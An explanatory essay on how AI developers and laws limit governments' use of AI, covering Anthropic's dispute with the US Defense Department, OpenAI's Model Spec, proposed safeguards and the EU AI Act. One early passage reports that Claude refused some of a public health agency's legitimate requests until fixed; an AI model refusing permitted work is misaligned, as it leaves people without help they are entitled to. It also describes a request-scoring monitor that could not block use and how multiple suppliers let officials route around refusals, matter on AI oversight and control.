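The rules may not apply to military models, where they matter most. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) says some specialised models "don't fully fit" it, and Anthropic told TIME that models for the US military "wouldn't necessarily be trained on the same constitution". The California Law Review essay calls this exclusion an "extraordinary admission".

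Separate versions for government have a practical purpose, because an agency that studies dangerous diseases needs answers that a company wouldn't give everyone. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, was using the commercial version of Claude, which refused some of the agency's requests until Anthropic and its partners fixed the problem.

OpenAI relies more on having its models follow instructions. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, published on 29 October 2026, organises the company's rules around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Faithfulness to human intent is the foundation, within limits that OpenAI sets. In the earlier *Our approach to the Model Spec*, OpenAI said that it wants models to follow a chain of command instead of deciding what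 would benefit humanity. It said that if it trained models to choose which instructions to obey based on OpenAI's view of what is good for society, it would be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level".

In the 2025 versions of its Model Spec, OpenAI promised not to let anyone use its models for persecution, mass surveillance or "eroding participation in civic processes", and applied this to all deployments. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, found the new text similar to the old in philosophy and practice. Because the promise applies to all deployments, on paper it covers government versions more clearly than Anthropic's constitution does. But it is mostly a promise about what customers may do, so it depends on OpenAI being able to see what they do.

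### Anthropic and the Defense Department

The US Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, began using Claude Gov, Anthropic's version of Claude for national security work, in March 2025. Anthropic's terms allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations but not mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025 the department asked for a contract that allowed "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two.

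The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out both sides' reasons. Anthropic said that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and that AI enables kinds of surveillance that existing law "was not written to address". On 24 February, Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth called these concerns understandable but said that other vendors had never raised them and would never hold "veto power" over his department.

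Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. Otherwise, he would either label it a supply chain risk, which suggests a danger of spying or sabotage, or use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without the restrictions. Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth barred military contractors from doing any business with the company. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War*, no other American company had been labeled a supply chain risk by September.

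Anthropic sued in two courts, because the department had used two different laws, and the courts disagreed:

- **California.** On 27 August Judge Rita Lin ruled that the government had illegally punished Anthropic for its public criticism and had denied it a fair process. She cancelled the designation under one law, the ban on contractors' dealings with Anthropic, and other agencies' measures under Trump's order. She doubted that officials really feared sabotage, since they had threatened to treat Claude as essential to national security and kept negotiating for it after the ban. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reported that an appeal was likely.
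- **Washington, D.C.** On 25 September a federal appeals court upheld the department's exclusion of Claude under the other law by two votes to one. The majority found that weighing the risks of new technology was Hegseth's responsibility and that he had not violated the Constitution, according to Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. At a hearing in May, the two judges later in the majority had suggested that AI's unpredictability and the department's distrust of Anthropic could be reason enough (Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026)).

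The Defense Department can therefore keep Claude out of its own systems for now, but Lin's order blocks the wider measures. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court in Washington to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives Hegseth "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). Morse thinks the full court will probably agree, because it has reversed such rulings in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026). The Washington case was still open in November, and a government appeal in the California case was pending in October.

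Both sides now accept that Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing its terms. It could not see directly how the department used Claude Gov. A monitor recorded a risk score for each request, but Anthropic could not read the scores and the monitor could not block anything. This undermines the government's original claim that Anthropic might interfere through a back door. It also means the contract could not have stopped officials from secretly using Claude for surveillance. The restrictions did make the department ask for permission, and the disagreement then became public.

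### Should companies be able to refuse?

The main objection to such restrictions is that voters chose the president, not Anthropic. Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, wrote that military authority belongs to the commander-in-chief and his department, "not a tech company", according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of 'advanced AI tools' in Iran conflict*. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business. But he argues that a supplier the military depends on creates uncertainty if it keeps control over lawful uses.

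The objection applies whatever a company's politics, since a supplier could also refuse to help a left-wing government enforce environmental law. An essay in Lawfare adds that talk of Claude's good character hides the fact that power lies with the company that builds, configures and sells it.

But a company that declines a contract is not overruling the government. Nobody disputed that the department was free to choose another supplier, and Anthropic had offered to help it switch. If a company states its limits before it signs, and the government has time to replace it, the decision stays with the government. The objection would be much stronger if there were no good alternative, or if a company withdrew its model in the middle of a military operation.

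Like law-following AI, "all lawful uses" makes the law the limit. But under the department's proposed contract, its own lawyers would normally decide what was lawful, whereas a law-following agent would check for itself.

Neither would necessarily prevent mass surveillance. US agencies have bought location records and other personal data from commercial brokers without a warrant, and AI could combine such records into detailed profiles of millions of people. Congress should decide whether to allow that. Until it does, a company's refusal to help may be the only limit, but the company can change its mind or lose the contract.

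If a president can cancel a company's contract for refusing the government's terms and also stop thousands of contractors from dealing with it, other suppliers will be less willing to refuse. The wider ban would discourage them more than the loss of one contract. *Dispatch from Anthropic v. Department of War Summary Judgment* (2026) reported in July that a pending defence bill would bar the government from labelling a domestic company a supply chain risk for declining contract terms.

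### Approval, logs, inspectors and suppliers

Public safeguards don't depend on a company's conscience, but most need a legislature or court that is willing to confront the leader.

| Safeguard | Who would enforce it | How a leader could weaken it |
|---|---|---|
| Legislative approval before agencies use powerful AI | Legislators, who control the money | Veto the law, interpret it narrowly or classify the system |
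| Logs that officials cannot secretly alter | A court or auditor with its own copy or check | Use a system that keeps no log |
| An independent AI inspector | Technical staff with access to secret systems | Dismiss the inspector or leave the post empty |
| Several suppliers | Procurement officials, under rules set by law | Give sensitive work to the most obedient supplier |
| Experts and AI tools for courts and legislatures | Judges and legislators | Withhold information or rely on a loyal majority |

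O'Keefe and colleagues ask whether Congress should have to approve individual AI systems for particular functions. If Congress approved a tool only for summarising tips, agencies could not legally use it to score officials' loyalty. But US agencies list more than 3,600 uses of AI, far too many for legislators to examine. Approval would be more workable if it covered only systems that affect arrests, audits, benefits, elections, the dismissal of officials or the use of force. Rozenshtein, who also suggests congressional authorisation, admits that a president could veto such a law and that a veto-proof majority is hard to imagine.

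An agency can protect a log of searches by giving each entry a short code computed partly from the code before it. If someone changes or deletes an old entry, the later codes no longer match. The agency could send the latest code to a court every night, so that judges could later check whether anyone had rewritten the record without learning anything about the searches. This method cannot reveal a search that the system never logged.

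In January 2025, Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general. A judge ruled in September that he had broken the law, which required advance notice to Congress and detailed reasons, but she did not reinstate them. *Trump v. Slaughter* may make it even harder for Congress to protect an AI inspector within the executive branch from dismissal. An inspector at the Government Accountability Office (GAO) would be safer, because GAO works for Congress and the president alone cannot dismiss its head. GAO would still need access to classified systems.

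Using several AI suppliers stops any one of them from holding a veto, but it can also make refusals easier to get around. Suppose five suppliers each have an independent 80 percent chance of refusing an improper request. If any of them can do the work, the government has a 67 percent chance of finding one that agrees. If one supplier's system must approve what another's does, the chance that both agree is 4 percent. The way suppliers' roles are arranged therefore matters more than the number of suppliers, and the law would have to stop officials from replacing any supplier that refused.

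**Courts and legislatures.** Rozenshtein wants Congress to restore the Office of Technology Assessment, the technical advisory body it closed in 1995, and to give courts access to AI experts. O'Keefe and colleagues raise more ambitious possibilities, such as government AI that automatically reports to congressional committees and complies with subpoenas and court orders. They also ask whether AI could help legislators from both parties negotiate and draft a quick response to an abuse of power. Better tools would help a legislature that lacks information, but that was not the problem in Peru in 1992, when Congress knew what Fujimori had done.

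### US bills and the EU AI Act

As of 4 December 2026, members of Congress had put forward three major proposals on advanced AI, none of which was law, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* in the publication Transformer. The MONITOR Act, the SAFE AI Act and the FRONTIER Act would all set up evaluations of advanced models. The MONITOR Act would also require approval before a company releases such a model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for some harms.

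Their main provisions restrain developers, not the government's own use of AI, so an agency could buy an approved model and use it to search for disloyal officials. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, part of the executive branch, and let the government block dangerous models. Blocking them could prevent serious accidents, but a leader who controlled the regulator could threaten to block a supplier's models if it refused an improper request. The defence bill on supply chain labels is narrower, but it would restrain the government directly.

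The European Union's AI Act applies to public authorities as well as companies. Since February 2025 it has banned several practices that would be useful to a leader who wanted to identify opponents:

- using biometric data, such as facial images, to infer someone's political opinions
- inferring employees' emotions at work, except for medical or safety reasons
- scoring people on their social behaviour in ways that lead to unjustified or unrelated harm
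- live facial recognition by police in public places, except for a few serious purposes and normally with prior approval from a court or independent authority.

The act classes many other government systems as high-risk, including some that help officials make decisions about benefits, asylum, policing or dismissing staff. Public bodies that use these systems must assess their effects on people's rights, assign trained people to oversee them and keep their logs for at least six months. These rules were due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying most of them until December 2027 at the latest. The original act gives public authorities until 2030 to make many older systems comply.

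The EU's AI Act might not have covered Turkey's FETÖ-meter even if Turkey had been in the EU. The act excludes software that only applies rules written entirely by people, and the FETÖ-meter was a navy spreadsheet that scored people using fixed points.

The act also exempts systems that governments use exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whether a public agency or a private company runs them. A system loses the exemption if police also use it to investigate ordinary crime. A leader could therefore try to claim the exemption by describing surveillance of opponents as national security work. The EU's Court of Justice has held in privacy cases that a government cannot escape EU law merely by invoking national security, but the court can only rule on such a claim after someone brings a case.

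National authorities do most of the enforcement of the EU's AI Act, and each country decides how far those authorities can fine its public bodies. In March 2025 Hungary's parliament, then controlled by Viktor Orbán's party, allowed police to use facial recognition to identify people at banned gatherings, including Pride marches. The government said the ban protected children, while rights groups argued the surveillance broke the AI Act. The European Commission can take a government to the EU's Court of Justice, but that often takes years, and the Budapest Pride march was three months away.
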